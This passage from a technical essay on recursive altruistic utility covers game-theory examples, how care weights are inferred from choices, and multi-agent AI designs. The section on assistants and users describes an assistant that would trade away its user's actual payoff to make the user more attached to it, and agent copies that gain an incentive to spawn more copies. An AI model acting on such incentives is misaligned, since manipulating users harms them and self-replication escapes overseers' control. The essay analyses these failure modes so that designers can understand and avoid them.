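The first generation would leave 32 instead of 30.4 if the second passed on 8 of it. But the second generation, left with 32, would eat 25.6 and pass on 6.4. It cares about its child only a quarter as much as about itself, while the first generation cares about the grandchild three quarters as much as about the child. Because the first generation can't commit the second to passing on 8, it eats more itself and leaves 30.4.

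Both theorems exclude this case because what one generation eats limits what the next can eat. Letting people choose any amount, and giving a very low utility to anyone who chose more than remained, would remove that limit but make each person's utility depend directly on what earlier people ate. Heifetz has shown in separate work that when earlier choices don't restrict later ones, acting in turn is also efficient under the P-matrix condition.

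### When actions affect others directly

In most real dilemmas, what one person does changes the other's private payoff, so caring about the other person can change behaviour, sometimes for the better. In Jamison's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a private payoff of 0 if both cooperate and −6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −9. Jamison's altruists have a utility equal to half their own private payoff plus half the other player's utility. When two of them play, cooperating is better for each whatever the other does, and the outcome is efficient.

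Jamison also finds that it takes less altruism to cooperate with an egoist than with another altruist. The difference comes from the scale, because Jamison halves an altruist's private payoff but not an egoist's, so the same private loss changes an altruist's utility less. If everyone's private payoff counts in full, Anna cooperates when her weight on Ben is above 1/3, however Ben feels about her, because defecting raises her payoff by 3 and lowers his by 9. Jamison suggests instead that an altruist whom you betray takes some comfort in your gain, but that can't be the reason, because in a pair with constant weights, the other person's care for you never changes your ranking of outcomes.

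Care can also make things worse. Corts (2006), in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, shows that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish people wouldn't have. Suppose two colleagues use an old shared calendar and could each move to a better one. Their private payoffs, with Anna's first, are:

| | Ben moves | Ben stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna moves | 3, 3 | 2.5, 0 |
| Anna stays | 0, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

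Selfish colleagues both move, because moving is better for each of them whatever the other does. If each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's utility, both moving is still an equilibrium, with utilities of 6 each, but both staying is now an equilibrium too, with utilities of 4 each. If Anna moved alone, her utility would fall from 4 to 3.33, because she would leave Ben stranded. In the second equilibrium, each stays for the other's sake, and both are worse off than if they had both moved.

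Corts's other result is that when people care about others but less than about themselves, total welfare can be lower than among selfish people even without a coordination problem. For example, suppose Anna can check Ben's reports before they go out, and Ben can write them carefully or carelessly. Their private payoffs are:

| | Ben is careful | Ben is careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna checks | 9, 13 | 1, 18 |
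| Anna doesn't check | 10, 10 | 4, 8 |

A selfish Anna never checks, so a selfish Ben is careful, and their private payoffs total 20. With weights of 0.5, Anna always checks, because checking raises Ben's payoff by more than twice as much as it reduces hers. Ben then becomes careless and leaves her to fix the mistakes, because this saves him 5, while the extra work lowers her payoff by 8, which he counts as only 4. Their private payoffs then total 19.

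The efficiency theorems don't apply to either case, because Anna and Ben directly affect each other's private payoffs. Anna's move to the new calendar makes the old one useless to Ben, and her checking changes how carelessness affects his payoff. When both colleagues keep the old calendar, the outcome isn't Pareto optimal. The careless reports reduce total utility but are still Pareto optimal, because no other outcome gives Ben as much utility. Even where the theorems apply, they don't guarantee the highest total utility. If Anna influences only her own private payoff and puts a weight of 0.5 on Ben, who puts −1.5 on her, she will still maximize that payoff, although the sum of their utilities would be higher if she did worse.

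## Inferring the weights from what people choose

Every example so far started from known altruistic weights. An analyst advising a real couple has to infer them, either by asking the two people what they would choose or by observing their actual choices. Both methods reveal how each person ranks outcomes, but they don't directly reveal whether Anna cares about Ben's private payoff or about his utility.

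### Conditions on the rankings

Simon and colleagues ask when such rankings can be turned into weights. They call Anna's preferences altruistic if she always welcomes a change that improves either her situation or Ben's and leaves the other's the same, with Ben's situation judged by his own standards. Two further conditions let the analyst give every outcome a number. The first is that if Anna is indifferent between two outcomes, either can replace the other in any comparison without changing her answer. The second is that if she ranks an outcome between a better one and a worse one, some compromise between those two is exactly as good to her as that outcome.

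For weights to exist, the number must also be the sum of a part for Anna and a part for Ben. With two people, this requires that certain pairs of trade-offs that leave Anna indifferent combine into another that also leaves her indifferent. With three or more, what she would give up for Ben must not depend on how Clara is doing. This excludes a direct concern for equality, which could make Anna more willing to help Ben when Clara is rich.

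The remaining condition is that Anna and Ben agree about the sizes of Ben's gains. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, illustrates such judgements with hovels, cottages, mansions and palaces. Suppose Anna would move from a mansion to a cottage if that let Ben move from a mansion to a palace, but not if it let him move from a hovel to a cottage. Her choices imply that Ben would gain more from moving to the palace than from moving to the cottage. If Ben's own choices imply the opposite, she is weighting her own idea of his payoff, and no single list of private payoffs fits both people's choices.

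Simon and colleagues exclude this by requiring that whenever one person regards an outcome as halfway between two other outcomes, the second person does too. Given the earlier conditions, they prove that this agreement is necessary and sufficient for both rankings to be weighted sums of the same two private payoffs. A second theorem extends the result to any number of people.

### From weights to formulas

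These theorems put the weights on private payoffs. To let people care about utilities, Simon and colleagues use the system

U₁ = αf + (1 − α)U₂

U₂ = βg + (1 − β)U₁

Each person divides a total weight of 1 between their own payoff and the other's utility. Simon and colleagues avoid the regress by solving the two equations together, as in the section on pairs. Making the weights sum to 1, as decision analysts usually do, keeps the system well behaved because the product of the altruistic weights, (1 − α)(1 − β), is below 1 unless α and β are both zero.

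The convention also limits what the analyst can find, because two people in a well-behaved pair can't both want to give some of their own share to the other. For two people, Simon and colleagues' formula rules out their closing suggestion that very altruistic people with well-behaved preferences might all want less of a private good for themselves.

In their main example, a couple chooses how spicy a restaurant should be, on a scale x from 0 to 1. Say that Anna's payoff is √x and Ben's is 1 − x. She puts 0.2 on her own payoff and 0.8 on his utility, and he puts 0.5 on each. Solving the equations gives

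U₁ = (f + 2g)/3

U₂ = (f + 5g)/6

If Anna cared only about her own payoff, she would choose 1. Because she cares about Ben, she prefers about 0.06, while he prefers 0.01. The analyst can advise them to choose a value between the two, but the model doesn't determine which one.

When care isn't additive, Simon and colleagues use the implicit function theorem to show that, near any solution, the utilities are functions of the private payoffs alone, provided the product of the two slopes isn't 1. In a variant of the restaurant example, Ben's utility is his own payoff times Anna's utility. Anna's utility is then 0.2f/(1 − 0.8g), and the couple should choose between 0.13 and 0.25. Very mild food makes Anna's utility almost zero, which now makes Ben's almost zero too.

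### Asking about utility

An analyst can find the altruistic weights by asking about utility directly. Simon and colleagues suggest asking a spouse whether they would cut their weekend leisure from four hours to two if this raised their partner's overall utility from its lowest possible level to its highest. Suppose Anna is indifferent to this trade, which would lower her private payoff by 3 units and raise Ben's overall utility by 10. Her weight on his utility is then 3/10, or 0.3.

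The question is easy to misunderstand. If Anna thinks only of how Ben's own life is going, she reports her reduced-form weight. In a pair this equals her altruistic weight, but in a larger group it doesn't. When three people each put 0.3 on the others' utilities, their reduced-form weights are 0.43. An analyst who mistakes 0.43 for the altruistic weight and solves the system will conclude that each person counts the others' payoffs at 0.75 of their own. This is real double counting, but it comes from the measurement rather than from how people care about each other.

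Small errors in the weights matter too. In a group of ten with equal weights, an analyst who records a weight of 0.1 when it is really 0.11 will conclude that each person counts another's private payoff at 50% of their own, when the true figure is 92%. Few people could answer questions about utility that precisely, so in a large, close-knit group the analyst would do better to ask about private payoffs.

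In a group of eight people, there are 56 weights on one another's utilities. Simon and colleagues reduce these to 16 altruistic weights by treating the group as an extra member. Each person cares about the group's success, which depends partly on the members' utilities. This works only if every member ranks outcomes for the rest of the group as the group does. In their example, eight volunteers would not promote their cause if each cared only about their own time. With a weight of 0.25 on the group, each prefers that everyone spend about an hour a week on promotion.

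### Working back from choices

An analyst who only watches choices learns how much of their own payoff each person would give up for a gain in someone else's. These are reduced-form weights, and she can recover the altruistic weights from them in four steps:

1. Put the reduced-form weights in a table, with ones on the diagonal.
2. Invert the table.
3. Divide each column by its diagonal entry.
4. Reverse the signs of the entries off the diagonal.

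The third step is necessary because choices don't reveal the scale of anyone's utility. If A is the weight matrix, inverting the table gives I − A with each column multiplied by an unknown factor. Since I − A has ones on its diagonal, the diagonal entries of the inverse are those factors.

For the mother, son and wife from the earlier sections, the mother's reduced-form weights are 0.53 on her son and 0.16 on her daughter-in-law. The son's are 0.4 on his mother and 0.3 on his wife, and the wife's are 0.1 on the mother and 0.25 on the son. The inverse is

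| | Mother | Son | Wife |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother | 1.27 | −0.68 | 0 |
| Son | −0.51 | 1.35 | −0.32 |
| Wife | 0 | −0.27 | 1.08 |

Dividing the columns by 1.27, 1.35 and 1.08 and reversing the signs gives back the original weights. The mother puts zero weight on her daughter-in-law, so she would help her only because she cares about her son.

That conclusion assumes that the mother cares about utilities. The same choices fit a mother who puts weights of 0.53 and 0.16 directly on the two private payoffs. As long as everyone's feelings stay fixed, choices can't show which description is true. But they can show that the recursive description would need negative weights, or that it doesn't exist.

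### A weight that looks like spite

Suppose Anna counts Ben's private payoff at 0.5 of her own, and Ben counts Clara's at 0.5 of his. Anna gives Clara's payoff no weight, and nobody cares about anyone else. The table and its inverse are

| Reduced-form weights | Anna | Ben | Clara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clara | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| Inverse | Anna | Ben | Clara |
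| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Clara | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are already 1, so only the signs need changing. Anna's recovered weight on Ben is 0.5, Ben's on Clara is 0.5, and Anna's on Clara is −0.25. If Anna cared about Ben's utility, she would also put a weight of 0.25 on Clara's payoff, because Ben cares about Clara. Anna's choices show no concern for Clara's payoff, so her weight on Clara must be negative in the recursive form to cancel this effect.

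Anna would not give up any of her own payoff to harm Clara, so she isn't spiteful in any ordinary sense. The negative weight matters when Ben makes a sacrifice. Suppose he can give up 1 unit of his own payoff to bring Clara 2.5. His utility rises by 0.25 and Clara's by 2.5, but Anna's falls by 0.5, so she would stop him if she could. Her objection looks more like protectiveness towards Ben than malice towards Clara.

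Green calls a person nonpaternalistic if they accept any change that doesn't harm their own interests and that everyone else accepts. Anna fails this test when she objects to Ben's gift. Under his other assumptions, Green proves that nonpaternalistic people have no negative recovered weights. An analyst can therefore look for objections like Anna's without inverting anything.

The same negative weight appears when one person plans over time. In *Discounting and Future Selves*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002) treat a person as a series of selves, one at each date, and recover the weights that each self puts on later selves' utilities. The recovered weight two periods ahead is the payoff weight for that period minus the square of the payoff weight one period ahead. If the payoff weights are 0.5 one period ahead and 0 two periods ahead, the result is again −0.25. If the only later payoff each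 self cares about is the next self's, with a weight of 0.5, the recovered weights alternate in sign for ever: 0.5, −0.25, 0.125, −0.0625 and so on.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull use the word "spite" for negative weights and consider them pathological in someone planning for their own future. They prove that no recovered weight is negative if all the payoff weights are positive and the ratio of each payoff weight to the one before never falls. For example, payoff weights of 1 for the present and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the next three periods give recovered weights of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.025.

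### Preferences with no recursive form

Suppose Anna and Ben both rank outcomes by the sum of their private payoffs, f + g. Every entry in their table is then 1, so its determinant is zero and it has no inverse.

We can see why by trying to write Anna's utility in terms of her own payoff and Ben's utility. His utility is already f + g, so hers has to equal his, with nothing added for her own payoff, and the same is true for him. This leaves U₁ = U₂ and U₂ = U₁, the system of Rawls's perfect altruists, in which neither payoff appears. Anna and Ben's preferences therefore have no recursive form, even though they are clear about everything that happens to them both.

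Green excludes such cases by assuming that, for each person, there are two outcomes that everybody else finds equally good but this person doesn't. Two people who maximise the same sum can't meet this condition, because whenever one is indifferent, so is the other.

The condition can also fail when no two people agree. Suppose Anna ranks outcomes by f₁ + f₃, Ben by f₂ + f₃, and Clara by 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂ + f₃. Clara's weights are the average of Anna's and Ben's, so she is indifferent whenever they both are, and the table has no inverse.

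Even when an inverse exists, the analyst has to check its diagonal entries. She can't divide by a zero entry, and a negative entry means the recovered system is perverse. For example, if each member of a couple gives the other's payoff twice the weight of their own, the four steps produce altruistic weights of 2 and 2. But both diagonal entries are −1/3, so solving the recovered system reverses both people's rankings.

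### Whether to keep the recursion

These failures strengthen the case for putting weights only on private payoffs. According to Ray and Vohra, Paul Samuelson considered the alternative in 1981. In his terms, a person's first-order utility depends only on their own consumption, and their second-order utility depends on everyone's first-order utilities. A third-order utility would depend on their own consumption and other people's second-order utilities, and so on. Samuelson didn't pursue this because, if the process converges, each person's utility is a function of the first-order utilities anyway.

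Kennaway's objection from the first section, that repeated vicarious utility is an echo, is also a reason to count Ben's private payoff only once. With two people, the echo doesn't change anyone's choices.

Hänni's *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* builds a model this way. Each person maximises a weighted sum of private payoffs, with a weight of 1 on their own and weights of zero or more on everyone else's. Only the ratios between the weights matter. In one example, a mother puts a weight of one half on her partner and on each of her children, and one ten-thousandth on each stranger, which is just enough for her to sacrifice herself to save ten thousand strangers. Complete altruism is a weight of 1 on everybody, and any number of people can be completely altruistic at once.

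This model seems better for predicting choices while feelings stay fixed. It covers every case the recursive model covers, as well as the two people who maximise the plain sum, and it doesn't require solving a system of equations.

The reply is that caring about someone includes caring about what that person cares about. Sáez-Martí and Weibull argue that someone who values their future payoffs but ignores that their future selves will also look ahead suffers from "second-order myopia". Similarly, if Anna cares about Ben and Clara's illness ruins his year, Anna has a reason to want Clara to recover, even if Anna has never liked her. A model with direct weights can include that wish only as a separate weight unconnected to Ben.

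Whether Anna cares about Clara directly or only through Ben affects her choices when Ben's feelings change. In the chain from the section on groups, where Anna cares about Ben's utility and Ben about Clara's, Anna would give up 2 units of her own payoff to bring Clara 10. If Ben quarrels with Clara and his weight on her falls from 0.5 to 0.1, Anna's reduced-form weight on Clara falls from 0.25 to 0.05, and she no longer makes the sacrifice. She would still make it if the 0.25 had been a direct concern for Clara's payoff.

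So choices can provide evidence of recursion after all, if the analyst observes them before and after such a change. She needs at least three people, because in a pair neither person's ranking depends on the other's weight. Ben befriending somebody Anna has never met would be better evidence than a quarrel, since Anna may hear Ben's side of a quarrel and come to dislike Clara for her own reasons. If Anna cares about Ben's utility, she should become willing to give something up for this stranger as soon as she learns how much the friendship means to him.

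The recursive form can also be useful to someone who starts with weights on payoffs. Green starts with these weights and rewrites the weighted sums so that each person's utility depends on their own payoff and other people's utilities. Ray and Vohra cite this derivation to show that, under some conditions, Samuelson's second-order utilities are a special case of recursive ones.

Green examines John Stuart Mill's principle that a group may do whatever its members all want, as long as it doesn't damage the interests of anyone outside the group. Mill thought this permits some things that outsiders oppose. Green proves that, under his own assumptions, the principle permits only changes that nobody opposes.

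The recursive form makes it easier to tell whether Ben's gift to Clara leaves Anna worse off. The gift doesn't change Anna's private payoff, and it raises Ben's and Clara's utilities. If Anna's weights on those utilities aren't negative, the analyst can tell that she is no worse off without knowing how large the weights are. With weights on payoffs, the analyst has to compare Anna's concern for Ben's loss with her concern for Clara's gain. If Anna counts Clara's payoff at 0.25, as she would if she didn't care about Clara directly, the gift raises her utility by 0.125. If she counts it at zero, the gift lowers her utility by 0.5, and under Mill's principle Ben may still make it over her objection.

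## AI agents that care about caring agents

An analyst has to infer the weights that people already put on one another, but the developer of an AI agent sets some of the weights by choosing what quantity the agent will try to increase. That quantity works as the agent's utility whether or not the agent has feelings. If it includes the utility of a person or another agent who cares about this agent in return, the developer has created an interdependent system.

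### An assistant and its user

Suppose an assistant has no private payoff and puts a weight of b on its user's utility. The user has a private payoff of h and, having grown fond of the assistant, puts a weight of a on its utility. With U₁ for the user's utility and U₂ for the assistant's,

U₁ = h + aU₂

U₂ = bU₁

and the solution is

U₁ = h / (1 − ab)

U₂ = bh / (1 − ab)

For given weights a and b, the user's payoff h determines both utilities. If a is 0.5, b is 0.9 and h is 10, the user's utility is 18.2 and the assistant's is 16.4. Both rank outcomes by h, so the user's fondness for the assistant doesn't change either ranking. With positive weights, this holds only if ab is below 1. If a is 1 and b is 2, the exact solution is −h for the user and −2h for the assistant, and an assistant that acted on it would try to make h smaller.

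In this design, setting b high doesn't make the assistant more devoted, because an assistant with no other aims ranks outcomes by h at any positive b. A high b only brings the pair closer to the limit. The developer doesn't control a, which may grow as the user spends more time with the assistant.

But the assistant might be able to influence a, and its own utility rises with a when h is positive. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example nearly doubles both utilities. The assistant would even accept a fall in h from 10 to 5.2 if that made the user this much more attached. The user may not really be better off, since the gain comes entirely from the scale factor 1/(1 − ab), but the assistant would act as if the gain were real. An assistant that put weight on h itself would not have this incentive.

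When n users with the same weights share one assistant, the condition tightens to nab < 1, because care can return to the assistant through any of them. With both weights at 0.1, the system is well behaved for 99 users and has no solution for 100. The users also come to care about strangers through the assistant. With 50 users and these weights, each user counts every other user's private payoff at about 2% of their own.

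### Two assistants with no aims of their own

If two assistants care only about each other, like Rawls's perfect altruists, both utilities are zero unless the product of the weights they place on each other's utility is exactly 1. Habryka (2020), in *Comparing Utilities*, reposted part of an essay by Abram Demski, who illustrates this exception with two lovers who each give the other's utility a weight of 1.

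In software, an unintended preference is the more likely problem. Suppose the two assistants review each other's code, each gives the other's utility a weight of 0.5, and training has accidentally given the first a private payoff of 0.001 for every line it deletes. Both assistants then want as many lines deleted as possible, because they have no other reason to prefer one outcome to another. The developer can prevent this by making either assistant weight the user's private payoff heavily enough to outweigh such accidental preferences.

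### A growing number of copies

Developers can easily run many copies of the same agent. Suppose each of n copies puts a weight of 0.1 on every other copy's utility. By the equal-weight formula, the group is well behaved only if 0.1 × (n − 1) is below 1, so it can have at most 10 copies. The table gives the exact solutions. The second column assumes that every copy has a private payoff of 1, and the last two columns show how a copy's utility changes when one private payoff rises by 1.

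| Copies | Utility of each | Effect of own payoff | Effect of another copy's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 5 | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 11 | No solution | | |
| 12 | −10 | 0 | −0.91 |
| 13 | −5 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 21 | −1 | 0.82 | −0.09 |

Beyond the limit, benevolent weights produce spiteful rankings. With 13 copies, each gains as much from another copy's loss as from an equal gain of its own. If all the copies have the same goal, and therefore always equal private payoffs, groups of 12 or more rank every outcome backwards, preferring lower payoffs to higher ones. Copies that add up the rounds of care instead of solving the equations don't reverse their rankings, but their totals grow without limit.

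A developer who tests nine or ten copies would see no sign of this except large utilities. Those could also cause problems if a copy can decide whether to start another, because going from nine copies to ten doubles every copy's utility, even though the tenth has the same private payoff as the others. Demski notes that the usual arguments for adding up utilities apply to a fixed set of agents and don't explain how to value creating new ones.

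If the number of agents isn't known in advance, no fixed positive weight on each other agent's utility is safe, because in a large enough group the weights will sum to 1 or more. Putting a fixed weight, such as 0.9, on the average of the others' utilities keeps the sum at 0.9, so the utilities have a well-behaved solution at any group size. But each agent then cares less about each of the others as the group grows. It counts another's private payoff at 0.9 of its own in a pair, 0.5 in a group of ten and 0.009 in a group of a thousand. Putting the weights on private payoffs instead of utilities avoids this trade-off, because an agent can then count any number of others at 0.9.

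### How learning agents share rewards

Researchers who train groups of agents usually put the weights on payoffs. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards from its environment and gradually favors the actions that bring the most reward. To make the agents care about one another, researchers mix the rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Agent i then learns from

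R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σⱼ Rⱼ  (summing over every agent j other than i)

The rewards on the right-hand side are private payoffs that come directly from the game, so no agent's mixed reward enters another agent's formula. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, states that the transfers only redistribute the game's own rewards.

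Willis and colleagues looked for the largest s at which selfish agents learn to cooperate. They trained seven agents in each of two games. In Commons Harvest, apples regrow faster when more of them remain, and a patch that agents pick bare never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents stop picking to clean a river. The agents first learned selfishly, and then the researchers lowered s in steps. They repeated this process five times.

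In Commons Harvest, the average total reward was 208 when agents kept 46% of their rewards, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. Keeping less than 29% didn't raise it further. In Clean Up, it rose from 3,646 at 33% to a peak of 4,613 at 25%. In one recorded run of Clean Up, an agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples and earned only its share of the others' rewards. Sharing didn't help in a third game, where even selfish agents did better by picking the mushrooms that benefited everyone.

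An agent in Commons Harvest that keeps 29% of its reward passes about 12% to each of the other six, so it gives another agent's reward 0.4 times the weight of its own. At the peak in Clean Up, the weight is 0.5. If the agents cared about each other's utilities instead of rewards, altruistic weights of 0.133 and 0.143 could produce the same rankings. Both are just below the limit of 0.167 for seven agents. A developer who applied the 0.4 from the results to the other agents' utilities would far exceed that limit.

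More sharing isn't always better, even for payoffs. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents in the same cleaning game. Each agent's objective was the logarithm of its own expected total reward plus α times the sum of the logarithms for the others, so gains by agents that had little counted for more. With α at 1, the group ended up picking about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 when the agents maximised the plain sum of rewards. Under the plain sum, only two agents learned to pick apples. When α was varied, the more stable of the paper's algorithms did best at 0.7 and worst at 1.

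Xu and colleagues suggest that this result occurs because an agent that receives everyone's rewards has trouble telling which of them its own actions produced. Willis and colleagues mention the same difficulty, and their agents also did slightly better when they kept some self-interest than when they shared everything equally. The limit on mutual care does not cause Xu and colleagues' result, because their objective weights the other agents' expected rewards, each of which counts only that agent's own apples, and so is not circular.

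Mixing agents' rewards in training can also lead them to cooperate once each receives only its own reward. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, drew new mixing weights at random for every episode and gave each agent only a noisy reading of them, so an agent had to judge from another's behaviour whether it was a friend. Baker then tested agents from ten independent training runs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no reward mixing. They mostly cooperated with each other, while selfishly trained agents defected. They also defected more against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

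The clearest case of weights that would be impossible for utilities comes from robotics. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) adapts a rule from biology that an animal should help a relative if the benefit, multiplied by how closely they are related, is at least as large as the animal's own loss. The paper replaces relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of one's own. If Anna's task is twice as important as Ben's, he gives her progress a weight of 2 and she gives his a weight of 0.5.

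The two weights in every pair therefore multiply to exactly 1. In one simulation, eight robots had to reach their destinations without crowding one another. One had an importance of 1,000,000, another had 1,000 and the other six had 1 each, so each of those six weighted the most important robot's progress a million times as heavily as its own. The other robots moved out of the most important robot's way, and some temporarily moved away from their own goals to do so. Butler and Egerstedt prove that, when influence between robots is mutual, their rule makes the group's total progress, weighted by importance, converge.

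These weights cause no trouble because they apply to each robot's progress towards its own goal. In effect, all the robots maximise the same weighted sum of private payoffs, so even a weight of a million doesn't lead to conflict. If the weights applied to utilities instead, the spectral radius for eight robots would be 7.

Researchers also model agents as caring about each other's private payoffs when they add other motives or explain altruism. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine altruism with a dislike of inequality, but still define altruism as utility that rises with another's payoff. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, study which preferences evolution would select, and they also add a multiple of the other player's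 payoff to a player's own. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) infers agents' weights from their behaviour, and assumes that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, which are also private payoffs.

None of these studies reports a trained system with recursive utilities. Predictions about such a system therefore have to come from the equations.

### Learning from another agent's estimated value

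A small change to the software could bring the circularity back. Many learning agents include a critic, a part that estimates how much reward the agent can expect. A developer who wants agents to care about everything the others care about might train each critic to predict its own agent's reward plus a weight times the other critics' current estimates. Those estimates already include care for other agents, so each round of training updates the critics' estimates based on one another.

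For nonnegative weights, the spectral radius of the weight matrix determines how fast errors shrink or grow. For example, if seven agents each put a weight of 0.133 on every other agent, the spectral radius is 0.8, and if every critic starts one unit too high, the error falls to 0.11 after ten rounds. With weights of 0.4, the spectral radius is 2.4, and the same starting error grows to about 6,300 after ten rounds.

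Critics usually move only a little of the way towards each new target. If they move 1% of the way, the error shrinks by 0.2% per round in the first group and grows by 1.4% in the second, where it doubles about every 50 rounds. Small steps therefore delay the failure but don't prevent it. If the developer caps the estimates, they can settle at either the cap or the floor, depending on where they started, as the capped couple's moods do.

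The limit can be much stricter when a task has many steps. Reinforcement learners usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. Suppose the developer adds the weighted estimates to the reward at every step:

Vᵢ = rᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼVⱼ + γVᵢ′

Here Vᵢ is agent i's estimated value, rᵢ is its reward for the step and Vᵢ′ is its estimated value one step later. An agent now counts the others' whole future again at every step. If circumstances stay the same from step to step, Vᵢ′ equals Vᵢ, and solving for Vᵢ divides the other terms by 1 − γ. The effective weights are therefore aᵢⱼ/(1 − γ), so the spectral radius of the original weights has to be below 1 − γ.

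With γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, an agent that cares about no other agent has a value of 10. Two agents that put a weight of 0.05 on each other have a value of 20 each. With weights of 0.2, which would be safe for an ordinary pair, their estimates grow without limit. With γ at 0.99, even weights of 0.01 are too large. If the developer added the other agents' rewards at each step instead of their estimated values, weights of any size would work.

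### Losing influence by caring first

Suppose AI agents form a coalition that acts on the average of its members' utilities. The first agent cares only about its own private payoff, f. The second has a private payoff of g and also puts a weight of 0.5 on the first agent's utility. Their utilities are f and g + 0.5f, so the coalition ranks outcomes by 1.5f + g. If the second agent had been selfish too, both payoffs would have counted equally, so its caring reduced the relative weight of its own payoff.

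Demski gives an example with five siblings in which the payoff of the most caring one gets the least weight. Each sibling puts a weight of 0.1 on every other sibling's utility, except Primus, who puts 0.2 on each. Once the system is solved, the sum of all five utilities gives Primus's private payoff a weight of 1.77 and each other sibling's 1.94. The other four also favor one another over Primus. Relative to their own payoff, each gives Primus's a weight of 0.149 and each other sibling's 0.162. This is because Primus's utility puts more weight on the others' utilities, so caring about Primus's utility adds more weight to their payoffs.

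Demski objects that this punishes altruism. In the extreme case, the altruists all rush to help a perfectly selfish member who does nothing in return. Demski therefore suggests that care should count only other people's personal preferences. Each sibling other than Primus would then count each of the others at 0.1. This solves only part of the problem, because if the coalition still adds up utilities, Primus's payoff counts at 1.4 and each of the others' at 1.5. To treat them equally, the coalition would have to add up private payoffs.

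In the discussion under the essay, Demski extended the worry to the order in which agents join. If a coalition takes an equal average of its current utility function and each newcomer's, the last to join has half the influence, so everyone has a reason to wait. Recomputing the average over all the members each time an agent joins fixes this, but it doesn't protect an agent that already cared about the others before joining. Suppose three selfish agents have formed a coalition, and a fourth has a utility function that gives half the weight to its own payoff and half to the average of theirs. After all four average their utilities, the fourth agent's payoff has 12.5% of the weight and each of the others has 29.2%. If the fourth agent had stayed selfish, each payoff would have had 25%.

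A commenter replied that this is the right outcome. If Primus cares more about the others, helping them partly satisfies Primus too, so a group that wants to satisfy everyone has less need to attend to Primus's own payoff. The commenter also thought that ignoring what people want for their friends fails to respect their preferences. On this view, agents should deal with bad incentives through their strategy, and those incentives shouldn't affect how anyone defines utility.

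Demski agreed that caring about people includes caring about whom they care about, but didn't know how to balance this against the incentives. Demski pictured an agent that exists "before" altruism and chooses whether to care, and wanted rules that would be fair to it. The commenter answered that an agent that chooses to care about the coalition as a strategy deserves a reward for that choice, but an agent that values the other members for their own sake doesn't need a reward. The commenter would base the coalition on what its members would want after ideal reflection, which mostly shouldn't depend on when they joined.

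The commenter's answer seems right for agents whose concerns are already fixed. If a coalition wants to give Primus what Primus wants, it should count Primus's wishes for the other siblings. Demski's worry matters more when somebody can choose an agent's concerns, as developers can. A company that expects its agent to join a coalition, and wants the agent's own task to count, has a reason to build it selfish. Adding up private payoffs removes that reason, but only if the coalition can tell private payoffs from care. A company could, for example, describe its agent's concern for its customers as part of the agent's private payoff.

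Demski also described a strategy that rewards altruism directly. An agent gives each other agent the weight it receives from that agent, plus a little more, so two agents using the strategy end up fully cooperating. This works if the weights apply to private payoffs and stop at 1, since both agents then maximise the same sum. If the weights apply to utilities, the utilities normally have no solution once both weights reach 1. Two agents that start at zero and each go 0.05 above the other reach that point after 20 rounds.

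### Care for all beings

In Buddhist tradition, a bodhisattva vows to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, propose this vow as a design principle for AI. They define stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its best state, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the ability to find and seek that relief. They argue that widening an agent's care to include others' stress also increases its intelligence, because the agent then has more to notice and work on.

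Whether unlimited care breaks the bound depends on who cares in return. A single AI could put a weight of 1, or 1,000, on every being's utility, and the system would be well behaved if those beings' own mutual care was well behaved and none of them cared about the AI's utility. The problem arises when agents care this much about one another. Two agents that put a weight of 1 on each other's utility are already at the limit. If eight billion beings all cared equally about one another's utilities, the weight each put on any other's utility would have to be below about one eight-billionth.

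Doctor and colleagues hope that both people and machines will widen their care, so the relevant case is one with many carers. They focus mainly on how far care reaches, and the equations allow care for unlimited numbers of beings if it fades fast enough with distance, as it can in an endless line of generations. But a vow to help all beings equally rules out fading, and any equal positive weight fails once enough beings share it.

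This bound disappears if agents care only about private welfare. Each agent would then try to reduce the stress that comes from every being's own condition, such as hunger or illness, but not stress about other beings' stress. Any number of agents could count everyone equally, and they would all rank outcomes in the same way. Doctor and colleagues' wording allows this version, because they suggest that sensors that normally monitor an agent's own state could also take in information about others' states, which could be private states. But they also describe a feedback loop in which agents bring others' states into their own efforts to reduce stress. If each agent's stress then includes other agents' stress, an agent that monitors another's stress is partly monitoring its own.

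Doctor and colleagues say that an agent's goals disappear if its care extends over every possible state. The equations give no reason to expect the same of an agent that cares about every being. If it cares about everyone's private welfare, it has a definite goal as long as somebody's welfare can be better or worse. But with infinitely many beings, the total may be infinite whatever the agent does, even if it cares about private welfare rather than utilities.

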